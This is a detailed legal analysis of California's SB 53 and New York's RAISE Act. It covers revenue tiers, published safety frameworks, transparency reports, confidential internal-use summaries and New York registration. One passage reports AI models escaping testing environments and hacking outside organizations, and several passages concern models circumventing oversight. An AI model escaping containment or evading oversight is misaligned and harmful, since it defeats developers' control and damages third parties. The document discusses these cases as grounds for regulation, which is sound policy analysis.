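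Payments within a group can also be counted twice. Suppose a laboratory charges its parent $300 million a year to use its models, and the parent sells products built on them to the public for $350 million. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $650 million. Consolidated accounts, which treat the group as a single business and remove internal payments, give $350 million. The word "collectively" supports the $350 million figure, since the group received only that much from outside. But "gross" gives an attorney general some basis for using $650 million, and neither law mentions consolidation. Companies linked only by an individual owner may have no consolidated accounts, so someone would have to combine their figures for the test.

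A non-profit's accounts normally include donations as revenue, so a charity that received $600 million in gifts to train a model might meet the $500 million threshold, while a start-up that raised the same amount from investors would not. It is also unclear whether interest counts. A laboratory holding $3 billion at 4% earns $120 million a year in interest, which business accounts usually show separately from revenue, though some tax rules include it in gross receipts.

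Outsiders should also be careful with the revenue figures that AI companies publicize, which are often "annualized", meaning one month's sales multiplied by twelve. A company whose monthly sales rose steadily from $10 million in January to $60 million in December could announce annualized revenue of $720 million. Its revenue for the calendar year would be $420 million, which is below the $500 million threshold, so it would not count as large the following year.

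### From which date does a developer become large?

The test uses revenue from the last complete calendar year, so a fast-growing developer can remain in the lower tier long after its sales have passed $500 million. The example below uses a hypothetical company that has already trained a frontier model.

| Year | Revenue in that year | Revenue that decides its tier | Tier during that year |
|---|---|---|---|
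| 2026 | $900 million | $200 million (2025) | Frontier developer |
| 2027 | $400 million | $900 million (2026) | Large frontier developer |
| 2028 | $700 million | $400 million (2027) | Frontier developer |

This company might pass $500 million in sales by August 2026, but it would not become a large developer under SB 53 until 1 January 2027. Before that date, it would not have to publish a framework, and the Attorney General could not seek a civil penalty from it under the law. It would keep the heavier duties throughout 2027 even if its sales collapsed that year.

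SB 53 has no grace period for a developer that has just become large. New York's definitions and registration section have none either, and the registration section forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The company in the table would become a large frontier developer on January 1, 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect. It won't have final accounts for 2026 by then, and it can't write a serious safety framework overnight, so it would have to forecast its revenue in the autumn and prepare as if the forecast were right.

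Both laws use revenue for the preceding calendar year, although Steptoe describes the period as the preceding "fiscal year". A company whose financial year doesn't end in December therefore has to calculate its calendar-year revenue separately, and the two figures can fall on different sides of the $500 million threshold. For example, a developer whose financial year ends on 30 June might have sales of $160 million in the second half of 2025, $260 million in the first half of 2026 and $380 million in the second half. Its revenue is $420 million for its latest full financial year but $640 million for calendar 2026, which makes it large in 2027.

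Neither law addresses when a takeover turns a small frontier developer into a large one. Suppose a group with revenue of $10 billion in 2026 buys a small frontier developer on 1 July 2027. On the more literal reading, the developer becomes large the day the deal closes, because its new affiliate had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The other reading counts only companies that were already affiliates during 2026, which would postpone the change to 1 January 2028. The literal reading seems better to me on the wording alone, but it leaves the buyer no time to adjust, so a cautious buyer would have the safety framework ready before closing.

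### Is revenue a good measure?

Legislators wanted the revenue test mainly to spare small companies. The test also takes little work to apply unless a company's revenue is close to $500 million, because every company already tracks its revenue for its tax return and its investors.

The small-company argument is weak because the computing test already excludes nearly every company that people would call small. The start-ups that the revenue test exempts have low sales but are often large in other ways. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at a rent of $2 an hour. Newer chips lower the cost, but a company that can pay anything like that for one training run can also pay a few people to write a safety framework.

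That may change as computing gets cheaper. Companies well behind the leaders will be able to train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the revenue test will then protect the sort of business the legislators had in mind.

The main objection to the test is that revenue doesn't track risk. Two laboratories might train equally capable models, one selling access for $600 million a year and the other publishing its weights for free. Only the first must publish a framework, even though anyone who can get dangerous help from its model can get it from the second, and the second developer can't withdraw its model once people have copied it. The calendar-year lag makes this worse, since a model is capable as soon as training ends but earns revenue later. A laboratory that uses a powerful model only internally may have no sales.

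Defenders of the test can reply that revenue is meant to determine only how much work the state can reasonably ask of a developer, while the computing test measures danger, however roughly. Revenue also has some connection with exposure, because more people can misuse a model that has many paying customers. And a frontier developer with low revenue still has the lighter duties.

The last reply is weaker because neither attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a low-revenue developer that ignores those duties. Wanting to limit paperwork doesn't explain this, since a legislature could have kept the duties light and still let the attorney general penalize developers that broke them.

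California's legislators considered the risk from such developers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version of the bill would have required the Attorney General to report promptly to the Legislature, with a proposal, if the Attorney General found that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. Bringing those developers under the law would still have required new legislation. The final act does not include this reporting requirement.

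New York may act sooner. According to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would extend the law to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. A lab with $3 billion from investors and no product could meet that threshold long before its revenue reached $500 million.

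## What must a published safety framework contain, and how far does it bind?

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which both laws define as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The developer writes the framework, and no official has to approve it. But both laws require the developer to follow it, and a breach can lead to a civil penalty. The developer therefore chooses most of the specific safety rules it must obey under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

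### The ten subjects

The California Legislature listed ten subjects that a framework must address, and the New York State Senate copied the list with only trivial changes. The list doesn't set a standard for any of the subjects. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law requires any specific test, so it is unclear how much testing a developer has to do.

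Three of the subjects concern dangerous capabilities. The developer must describe how it sets thresholds for when a model might be capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, and how it tests models against them. It must describe how it applies mitigations (safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with nerve agents) based on the results, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

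OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets a typical threshold. It rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if the model could give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. To judge such a threshold, a reader also needs to know which tests the developer runs, what results it would count as crossing the threshold, and which safeguards must then work before release. Neither law makes a developer stop when its model crosses a threshold in its framework. The framework could let the chief executive approve the release of such a model, and a developer that followed that procedure would be complying.

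The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. A useful description would identify the third parties and specify whether they test the model before release, can test it with the safeguards switched off, and can publish results that the developer dislikes. It is unclear whether a developer may write that it uses no third parties. The words "using third parties" suggest that legislators expected some outside testing. But the developer only has to describe its approach, and a statement that it rarely uses third parties would do that. California's legislators also removed mandatory audits from SB 53 before passing it, which makes it hard to argue that this item requires outside testing.

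On cybersecurity, the developer must explain how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer, whether by outsiders or by its own staff. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Readers should learn which employees can access the weights, how the developer would detect copying, and what kind of attacker its defenses are meant to stop, since a defense that would stop a lone criminal might not stop a foreign intelligence service.

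The developer must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. That means explaining who watches for incidents, who decides whether an event qualifies, and what the company can do about a model that is causing harm. Neither law requires a shutdown procedure. Governor Newsom recommended one on 18 November 2026, along with a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

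On governance, the developer must also describe the internal practices that ensure it follows its own processes. This description should name the person or committee that can block a release. The developer must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A developer that writes only that leading standards "inform" its work has not explained what it took from them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides a template in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

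The last governance subject the framework must cover is how the developer revises it, including how the developer decides that it has modified a model substantially enough to owe a new transparency report. The developer therefore writes the criterion that determines how often it has to report. If it counts only a new original training run, it could make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning and claim that no new report is due. An attorney general could reply that "substantially modified" is a statutory phrase, so a developer can't define it however it likes.

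Finally, the framework must address catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) notes that this covers models the developer never releases. A company may use a model to write its own software for months before releasing the model to the public. The framework should explain which systems the model can reach during that time, how the company monitors it, and which tests it must pass before staff use it widely.

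Neither law defines "internal use", and events in 2026 showed why the definition matters. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that an OpenAI model escaped from a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude models also escaped theirs and broke into three outside organizations. On an ordinary reading, a company that tests a model on its own computers is using it internally, so its framework should address such risks. OpenAI has asked California to make this duty explicit by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls.

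### Would a framework written for California satisfy New York?

California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. Gluck thinks the different verbs may make no practical difference, although "handles" may suggest slightly more interest in what the developer actually does. Her comparison leaves out the words "in detail", which probably matter more than the verb.

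A developer might write, "We commission independent experts to test our most capable models where appropriate." That describes an approach to outside assessment, so it might be enough in California. It would probably fail in New York because it gives no detail about who the experts are, what they test or when the developer considers testing appropriate.

There is a good argument that New York's legislators intended this difference. They copied the rest of the sentence almost word for word, and courts usually assume that a legislature had a reason for changing wording it borrowed. The phrase also survived from the original RAISE bill, which required developers to describe many parts of their safety plans "in detail", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. A developer could respond that courts should read the two laws alike because Governor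 Hochul wanted a common benchmark with California. But requiring more detail is consistent with that aim, since a developer can use one detailed document in both states.

A developer would also have to check the content of its Californian document against New York law. For example, if the document's incident procedure allows 15 days to report to the state, a developer that took the full 15 days would break New York's 72-hour rule.

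DIGIT could use its rule-making power to explain what "in detail" means, and the RAISE Act allows it to consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. The Paypers reports that a new center at Binghamton University will work with DIGIT to review the frameworks that companies submit. SB 53 does not give any agency the task of reviewing frameworks.

### How a company's own rules become binding

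Both laws require a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The developer must set up what the framework describes to implement it, and then act accordingly to comply with it. For example, if a framework requires a safety committee to approve every release, a developer that never appoints the committee has failed to implement the framework. A developer that appoints the committee but releases a model without the committee's approval has failed to comply.

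Before these laws, a company that broke its voluntary safety policy mostly risked embarrassment, although consumer-protection law might have applied to a deceptive promise. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, failing to follow the published framework is unlawful even if nobody is harmed. An honest mistake may also be unlawful, because the good-faith exception in both laws protects statements and does not mention failures to follow the framework.

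How much this restricts a developer depends on how it words its commitments. Here are two hypothetical ones:

- General: "We assess our models for biological risks and apply safeguards appropriate to the level of risk."
- Numerical: "Before release, outside specialists make 500 requests for help with listed pathogens. We do not release the model unless our safeguards block at least 490."

If the safeguards block only 470 requests and the developer releases the model anyway, it has broken the numerical commitment, and one test record would prove it. To show a breach of the general commitment, an attorney general would have to prove either that the developer made no assessment or that 470 was not "appropriate", which experts could dispute. Two developers could therefore get the same result on the same test and release equally risky models, but the one that made only the general commitment would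 face less legal risk.

That is the main objection to letting developers write their own rules, and poor verification makes it worse. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Vague promises also make whistleblowing harder, because an employee can't easily tell whether the company has broken them.

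Ordinary legal advice may also encourage caution. The National Law Review advises developers to make sure their public commitments match their actual testing, approval and release practices, and to assign someone to each commitment. This advice is sensible, but a company whose practices fall short of its promises can follow it by improving the practices or, more cheaply, by weakening the promises.

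Supporters of the laws can reply that publication exposes vagueness, because researchers, customers and journalists can compare the documents. A developer that gives no test results or thresholds will look evasive beside a rival that does. Flexibility is also valuable because a developer can replace an outdated test in its own framework without waiting for a new law. A test written into law in 2025 might be too easy for every new model by 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees signs of an emerging consensus on this approach among governments.

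The statutes also put some limits on how vague a framework can be. A list of good intentions arguably doesn't qualify as "documented technical and organizational protocols". New York's penalty clause applies to a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", so the Attorney General could challenge an empty framework without proving that the developer violated it. Both legislatures declared that they wanted "standardized, and objective" information from developers, which would help an attorney general argue for a stricter reading.

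Those limits are hard to apply until a state explains how much detail is enough. In November 2026, Ziosi and her co-authors listed the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still faced. Phillips-Robins and Singer write that neither law provides a method for analyzing the internal-use reports developers submit, and warn that the laws could prove "merely symbolic" without effective enforcement.

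The original RAISE bill would have given companies less reason to write vague frameworks, because it set a minimum standard. Transformer reports that the bill required protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". It also barred a company from releasing a model if the company's own tests showed an unreasonable risk of such harm. In Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, unnamed sources complained that Hochul's rewrite watered down a bill that should have built on California's.

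California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has since moved toward minimum standards, recommending in November that the state, rather than the companies, set them and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Some developers also accept the need for more than self-written rules. Anthropic's proposal for federal legislation, for example, includes catastrophic-risk testing of covered models and licensing of evaluators.

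### What have the companies published?

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework expressly for SB 53. The company described its compliance plans on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called it the first major AI company to do so. Anthropic evidently accepts that the law covers it, since it refers to "frontier AI developers like ourselves" and describes the framework as its means of complying with SB 53 and other regulation.

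The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It describes a tiered system for evaluating models' capabilities in these areas, Anthropic's safeguards, and how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

Anthropic also kept its older, 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company says on its voluntary commitments page that the RSP remains voluntary and sets out what it believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. Anthropic can therefore make a more ambitious promise in the RSP without adding that promise to the document that SB 53 obliges it to follow. Critics would predict this kind of behavior, although a company could also have a good reason to separate its legal duties from its views on best practice.

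The separation may not be complete. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, so an attorney general could argue that the RSP is one too, whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic would probably win that argument, because the law requires only one framework and the company has said which document that is. But the law also bans any misleading public statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could break the law by falsely claiming to follow the RSP, even though the RSP is voluntary.

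OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published voluntary frameworks in 2025 before Newsom signed SB 53. Those editions predate the law, so they don't settle whether each company considers itself covered. They do show how differently developers can address the same subjects:

| Developer | 2025 document | How it sets its thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | *Preparedness Framework* (April) | "High" and "Critical" capability levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement |
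| Google DeepMind | *Frontier Safety Framework*, third version (September) | "Critical capability levels" in several areas, including harmful manipulation |
| Meta | *Frontier AI Framework* (February) | Starts from catastrophic outcomes and asks whether a model would uniquely enable them |
| xAI | *Risk Management Framework* (August) | Numerical limits on some test results |

Meta committed to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" risk level if the company could not reduce the risk. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, on conditions that included publicly acknowledging the change. A developer with a clause like OpenAI's in its SB 53 framework could lower its safeguards under that clause and still comply with the framework.

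xAI's numbers are easier to check than most commitments in these documents. One of its criteria for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models give false answers under pressure. An attorney general could readily establish whether a model met that limit. But the limit would allow a model to give dishonest answers in 49% of cases, so a precise commitment can still be a weak one.

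*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and three colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyze and reduce risks, and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The paper calculated that a company could reach 52% by combining the best practices already present in the twelve frameworks. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

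In separate ratings from July 2025, the non-profit SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers companies' safety practices more broadly, with frameworks as one of six areas. No company scored above C+ overall in its December 2025 edition.

These results support the claim that publication exposes weak frameworks, since the researchers could identify what was missing and which competitors did better. They don't show that exposure leads companies to improve. A framework that scores 20% doesn't necessarily break SB 53, because the researchers' criteria require much more than the law does. For example, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a numerical limit on risk. The scores also measure only what companies wrote, so a company could score well and ignore its framework.

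### Changing a framework

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it decides that no changes are needed, neither law requires it to publish or explain that decision.

A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. Neither law defines "material", but correcting a job title presumably doesn't qualify, while raising a danger threshold or dropping an outside test surely does. The developer can weaken the framework as well as strengthen it. Neither law sets a standard for the justification, so a developer could meet the requirement by writing that a safeguard was too expensive.

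Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its RSP shows what such a justification might look like. Under the previous version, Anthropic committed to safeguards that would reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic said it changed this approach because of "a collective action problem," since the overall risk depends on several developers. It described a case in which one developer pauses to implement safety measures while others do not.

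If the RSP had been Anthropic's SB 53 framework, that change would almost certainly have been material, and Anthropic would have had to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The explanation it gave would probably have been enough. Because the RSP is voluntary, the 30-day rule probably didn't apply, but Anthropic explained the change anyway. When it published its compliance framework, Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would stop developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly". This is accurate, but the rule still lets a developer abandon a commitment if it does so publicly.

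The 30-day period also allows a developer to release a model under a rule it has not yet published. Suppose a developer relaxes a testing rule on 1 March, releases a model under the relaxed rule on 5 March, and publishes the change on 31 March. For 26 days after the release, the public can read only the old rule, which the developer no longer follows.

The text doesn't settle whether the old rule still binds the developer during those 30 days. The developer could argue that, under the law, a company is expected to change its framework first and publish the new version later. An attorney general could reply that the 30 days are for preparing the documents, and that a developer must follow its published framework until it publishes a replacement. The attorney general's reading better fits the purpose of a transparency law. A cautious developer would publish the new rule before relying on it,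 since publishing it afterwards would presumably not excuse an earlier breach of the old one.

### What can a developer black out?

A developer may redact its published framework where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must say what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

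"Necessary" is a fairly high standard. A developer could reasonably hide the configuration of the systems that guard its weights, or the exact questions it uses to test for biological-weapons knowledge, since publishing those questions might help someone build a weapon. It would be harder to justify hiding the existence of a danger threshold or the name of the committee that approves releases, and avoiding embarrassment is not one of the listed reasons for hiding information.

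No agency has to approve a redaction in advance, and neither law automatically sends the state an unredacted copy. An attorney general who doubted a redaction would have to obtain the full text, probably through an investigation or a lawsuit. The five-year rule makes that possible. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to set up procedures for documenting redactions and keeping the originals. If DIGIT required developers to submit their frameworks, it could also try to require unredacted copies, though the RAISE Act doesn't mention them.

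The redaction rules apply only to information that the developer put in the framework. A developer that writes a detailed testing procedure and redacts half of it must explain the redaction. If it instead writes one general sentence about testing, it has nothing to redact and doesn't have to explain anything, even though readers learn less.

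## What must a transparency report say about a new model?

A transparency report describes a single model, unlike a framework, which covers all of a large developer's frontier models. Every frontier developer, even one with no revenue, must publish a report before or when it deploys the model. Only a large developer's report has to mention catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report seven basic items and large developers to add four summaries. The New York State Senate (2026) copied the list. The right-hand column shows what a large developer might write about a hypothetical model.

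| Who must include it | Required content | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | The developer's website | A link to the home page |
| All frontier developers | A way for a person to contact the developer | A web form |
| All frontier developers | The release date | 3 March 2027 |
| All frontier developers | Supported languages | English, Spanish and 40 others |
| All frontier developers | Types of output | Text and images |
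| All frontier developers | Intended uses | Writing, research and programming |
| All frontier developers | General restrictions or conditions on use | Adults only; no illegal use |
| Large only | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments made under the framework | Tests of help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of oversight |
| Large only | Summary of their results | The model crossed the biology threshold but not the other two |
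| Large only | Summary of how far outside evaluators were involved | One firm tested the biology safeguards for two weeks before release |
| Large only | Summary of other steps taken under the framework | The safety committee approved release after engineers added a filter |

The seven basic entries are brief, and they could be true of a harmless model or a very dangerous one. Readers wouldn't learn from them whether anyone had tested if the model could help with nerve agents, or what the tests found. Readers lose that information whenever a large developer wrongly treats itself as below the revenue threshold.

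The short report wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because neither law requires a report to state the developer's revenue, its tier or the number of operations used in training. A seven-item report from a company that earned $80 million looks the same as one from a company that forgot to count an affiliate's revenue. Neither company may make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a seven-item report doesn't have to mention it.

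The requirements are brief partly by design. The California State Assembly's analysis of the final amendments lists "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the changes, and a small company that has made no risk assessments has nothing to summarize. Still, a developer could easily state in one sentence whether it had tested for catastrophic risk. California's act encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports but doesn't require them to.

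### How much do the four summaries reveal?

A large developer must summarize the assessments it conducted "pursuant to" its own framework. If the framework calls for little testing, the summary can be short. The developer doesn't have to include tests it ran outside the framework.

xAI's frameworks show how this works. In the edition of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) set a limit for releasing a model, which was that it must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A summary of results under that framework could give the model's rate, say 3%, and readers would know that it had passed. The edition that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 doesn't contain that limit, or the limit on dishonest answers that the company had set in 2025. It provides for a decision on whether each risk is "acceptable", based on risk tiers and an overall judgment of the evidence.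 A report could summarize the result as "acceptable", and readers would have no published number to compare it with.

A result may be ambiguous even when a framework defines its tiers. OpenAI (2026) published the framework it uses for SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. It describes three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. According to the framework, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. A report that places a model in the second biology tier could therefore mean that the model gave novices meaningful help in tests, or that the tests were inconclusive. A good summary would specify which, though neither law expressly requires it.

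The developer must summarize the "extent" to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. This is still useful to readers, who would otherwise have to guess.

### What counts as deploying a model?

A developer must publish the report by the time it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. The definition sets no minimum number of users, so a developer that sells access to one bank in March and opens the model to the public in July must publish the report by the March sale. Both of xAI's frameworks allow for limited releases like this, in which only trusted partners and government agencies get a model's full functionality. If those partners use the model for their own work, xAI has deployed it.

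Giving a model to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it doesn't count as deploying it. This exception lets an outside firm test the model before the developer writes the report, which has to summarize such tests. But a developer might try to stretch the exception to cover an early release that it calls a preview, by arguing that it is collecting feedback. That argument is plausible if the release is limited to 200 invited testers, but much weaker if it is an app that anyone can download, especially if the developer charges for it.

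A developer doesn't deploy a model by letting its own staff use it, because they aren't third parties. Affiliates are a harder case because neither law defines "third party". Suppose a developer gives a model to its parent company, where 50,000 employees use it. The developer could argue that the two companies count as one, as they do for the revenue test. But the parent is probably a third party, because the legislators mentioned affiliates where they wanted to group companies together and didn't mention them here.

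### When does an updated model need a new report?

Developers often change a model after its release, and both laws require a new report for a "substantially modified version". A large developer defines in its own framework which changes are substantial, so this is a second boundary that developers set for themselves, after the coverage tests. A smaller frontier developer also owes the new report, but it has more freedom because it has no duty to publish a framework, and the public may never see its criterion.

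Whether an updated model needs a new report can depend on which earlier version the developer compares it with. Suppose a framework calls for a new report when a model's score on a test of hazardous biology rises by at least 15 percentage points. A developer whose monthly updates each add 4 points would never need a new report if it compared each version with the one before. If it compared each version with the last one that had a report, the fourth update would need a new report because the score would have risen by 16 points.

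It is also unclear whether changing the safeguards around a model counts as changing the model. A developer might remove a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, leave the weights untouched, and argue that the model is the same. But both laws define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough for an attorney general to argue that the filter was part of the model. Removing the filter could matter more to public safety than another round of training would.

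Some rounds of training may not require a report. The test for whether a model passes 10^26 operations counts computing used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", while the reporting rule refers to a model that is "substantially modified". Courts often assume that different words have different meanings, so a developer could have to count a small update towards the threshold without having to publish a new report on it.

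xAI's December framework states that it complies with SB 53, but it doesn't explain how the company decides whether a modification is substantial. The closest it comes is a list of information that xAI "may publish", including benchmark results "upon new major releases". The June edition names "the release of an updated model" as one event that may prompt a smaller evaluation, again without defining a substantial modification. On their wording, both editions omit something that SB 53 requires a framework to describe. xAI could reply that the law asks only how it "approaches" the subject, but neither edition describes an approach to this part of it.

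Without a published criterion, readers can't tell from product names when to expect a report. According to xAI's December document, training of Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 began in about September 2024, and training of Grok 4.1 began in about May 2025. These dates are from before SB 53 took effect, but they illustrate the difficulty, because neither the names nor the dates show which of these are new models and which are modified versions of another.

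*More on SB 53* also criticizes the law for not specifying who must report when somebody other than the original developer modifies a model. The statute partly answers this by placing the duty on a frontier developer that deploys the modified version. But the original developer hasn't deployed a version that someone else made from its published weights, so if whoever made it isn't a frontier developer, nobody has to report on it.

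### Can a system card serve as the report?

Many developers already publish a system card or model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. Under both laws, a developer that includes the required information in such a card does not need to write a separate report. A large developer's card must contain all eleven required entries, including the role of outside evaluators, but a document that does so in three pages could comply.

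Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes the company's system cards as covering capabilities, safety evaluations and risk assessments, which correspond to the first two summaries. To serve as a full transparency report, each card must also cover outside evaluators, the other steps taken under the framework, and the seven basic items. The last two summaries are especially worth checking for, because a card can contain pages of test scores without explaining who ran the tests or who approved the release.

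Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025, before either law existed, shows what the rule changes. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released the model without a model card, although it had promised governments that it would disclose its models' capabilities and risks. A spokesperson said that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including "assurance evaluations", and that documentation was "forthcoming".

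If SB 53 had applied to that release, the missing card would have been a violation from the first day, unless Google had published the information elsewhere. The spokesperson's statement would not have been enough, because it mentioned assessments without giving results and did not mention outside evaluators or any other steps under Google's safety framework. Promising to publish documentation later would not have helped either, because the report is due at deployment.

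Google then published a six-page card. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called its safety information "meager". Google said a fuller technical report would follow with the final version. SB 53 sets no minimum length for a summary, so six pages could be enough. The law might therefore not resolve Bankston's complaint about the lack of detail, but his complaint about lateness would now have a legal basis.

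OpenAI issued no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because, Fortune reported, the company considered it "not a frontier model" compared with its reasoning models. That explanation would not be enough today, because the 10^26-operation test applies to each model separately, even if the developer sells a more capable one. However, the developer would still count the operations itself.

### What goes to the state in confidence?

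The public reports don't cover models that a company uses only internally. For those models, a large developer must send summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to OES in California and to DIGIT in New York. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests.

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model in January 2027, lets its engineers use it all spring and summer, and releases it in September. The public gets a transparency report at release, and would get none if the developer never released the model. If the developer assesses the risks of internal use in February, each state should receive a summary of that assessment in the spring, since the default schedule is every three months.

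The public report covers assessments made under the framework, but the confidential summaries must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. If Anthropic assessed such a risk under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, the state would still be entitled to a summary.

However, a developer can summarize only the assessments it makes. OpenAI's framework applies to models the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", for risks from models that circumvent oversight. Its statement of scope doesn't identify those cases. xAI's December framework provides for a review of catastrophic risks "before extensive rollout" inside the company, so each such rollout should produce a review to summarize. Neither law specifies what a summary must contain.

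The two states also differ on who controls the schedule. In California, the developer may replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by informing OES in writing, and it doesn't need OES's approval. To challenge a developer that chose to report once a year, the Attorney General would have to argue in court that a year was unreasonable. In New York, the developer may request a different schedule, but the three-month rule applies until DIGIT agrees. A company can send both states the same summaries on the same dates by keeping to the three-month default, but it needs DIGIT's consent to use any other schedule in both.

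New York's officials can also share internal-use summaries more widely. DIGIT may pass them to other government bodies and must consider passing them to the Attorney General. California's act lets OES forward incident reports and whistleblower reports, but that clause doesn't mention internal-use summaries, and only staff with "a specific need to know" may access the summaries. California's Attorney General, who enforces the law, may therefore not see them routinely.

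A frontier developer that has little revenue and uses its model only internally owes no transparency report, because it hasn't deployed anything, and no framework or confidential summaries, because it isn't large. Unless a critical safety incident occurs, it can run a model trained with more than 10^26 operations for years without sending either state a document about it.

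## What does New York's registration add?

California has no filing in which a developer tells the state that SB 53 covers it. OES can see which companies send it confidential risk summaries, but anyone else who wants a list of covered companies has to infer each company's status from what it has published on its website.

New York requires a large frontier developer to register by filing a disclosure statement with DIGIT, which must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Under section 1428 of the act, as the New York State Senate printed it, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless its statement is current and it has paid its share of DIGIT's costs. Registration is not a license, because DIGIT doesn't assess the developer's models before accepting a statement, and the section has no procedure for refusing or canceling one.

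### What must the disclosure statement contain?

The statement must give the developer's identity, every name it does business under, its principal address and the address of each New York office. It must also name three contacts for inquiries about the act from DIGIT and other government bodies.

The most detailed item in the registration is ownership. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is whoever has the real benefit of the shares, even if they are in someone else's name. Based on the figures OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, OpenAI would have to list Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. A publicly traded developer lists only owners of 50% or more, and most widely held companies have none. If OpenAI went public, its next statement could omit both Microsoft and the Foundation.

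The drafting is ambiguous for a private developer with a publicly traded parent, because both rules seem to apply. If the parent owned 90% of the developer and an investment fund owned 10%, the developer would have to disclose the fund under the 5% rule but not under the 50% rule.

Ownership details could help DIGIT identify a developer's affiliates, but only developers that already accept that they are large file them. A laboratory whose tier depends on whether an investor controls it can decide that the investor doesn't, and then it doesn't have to file a list of its owners.

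The items listed in the statute don't show how a developer classified itself. They don't require the developer to state its revenue, name its affiliates, identify its frontier models or give the number of operations it used to train them. DIGIT could ask for all of this, because the act lets it design the form and requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". For example, if the form asked for the operation count of each model above 10^25, DIGIT would learn which models a registered developer had placed just under the threshold.

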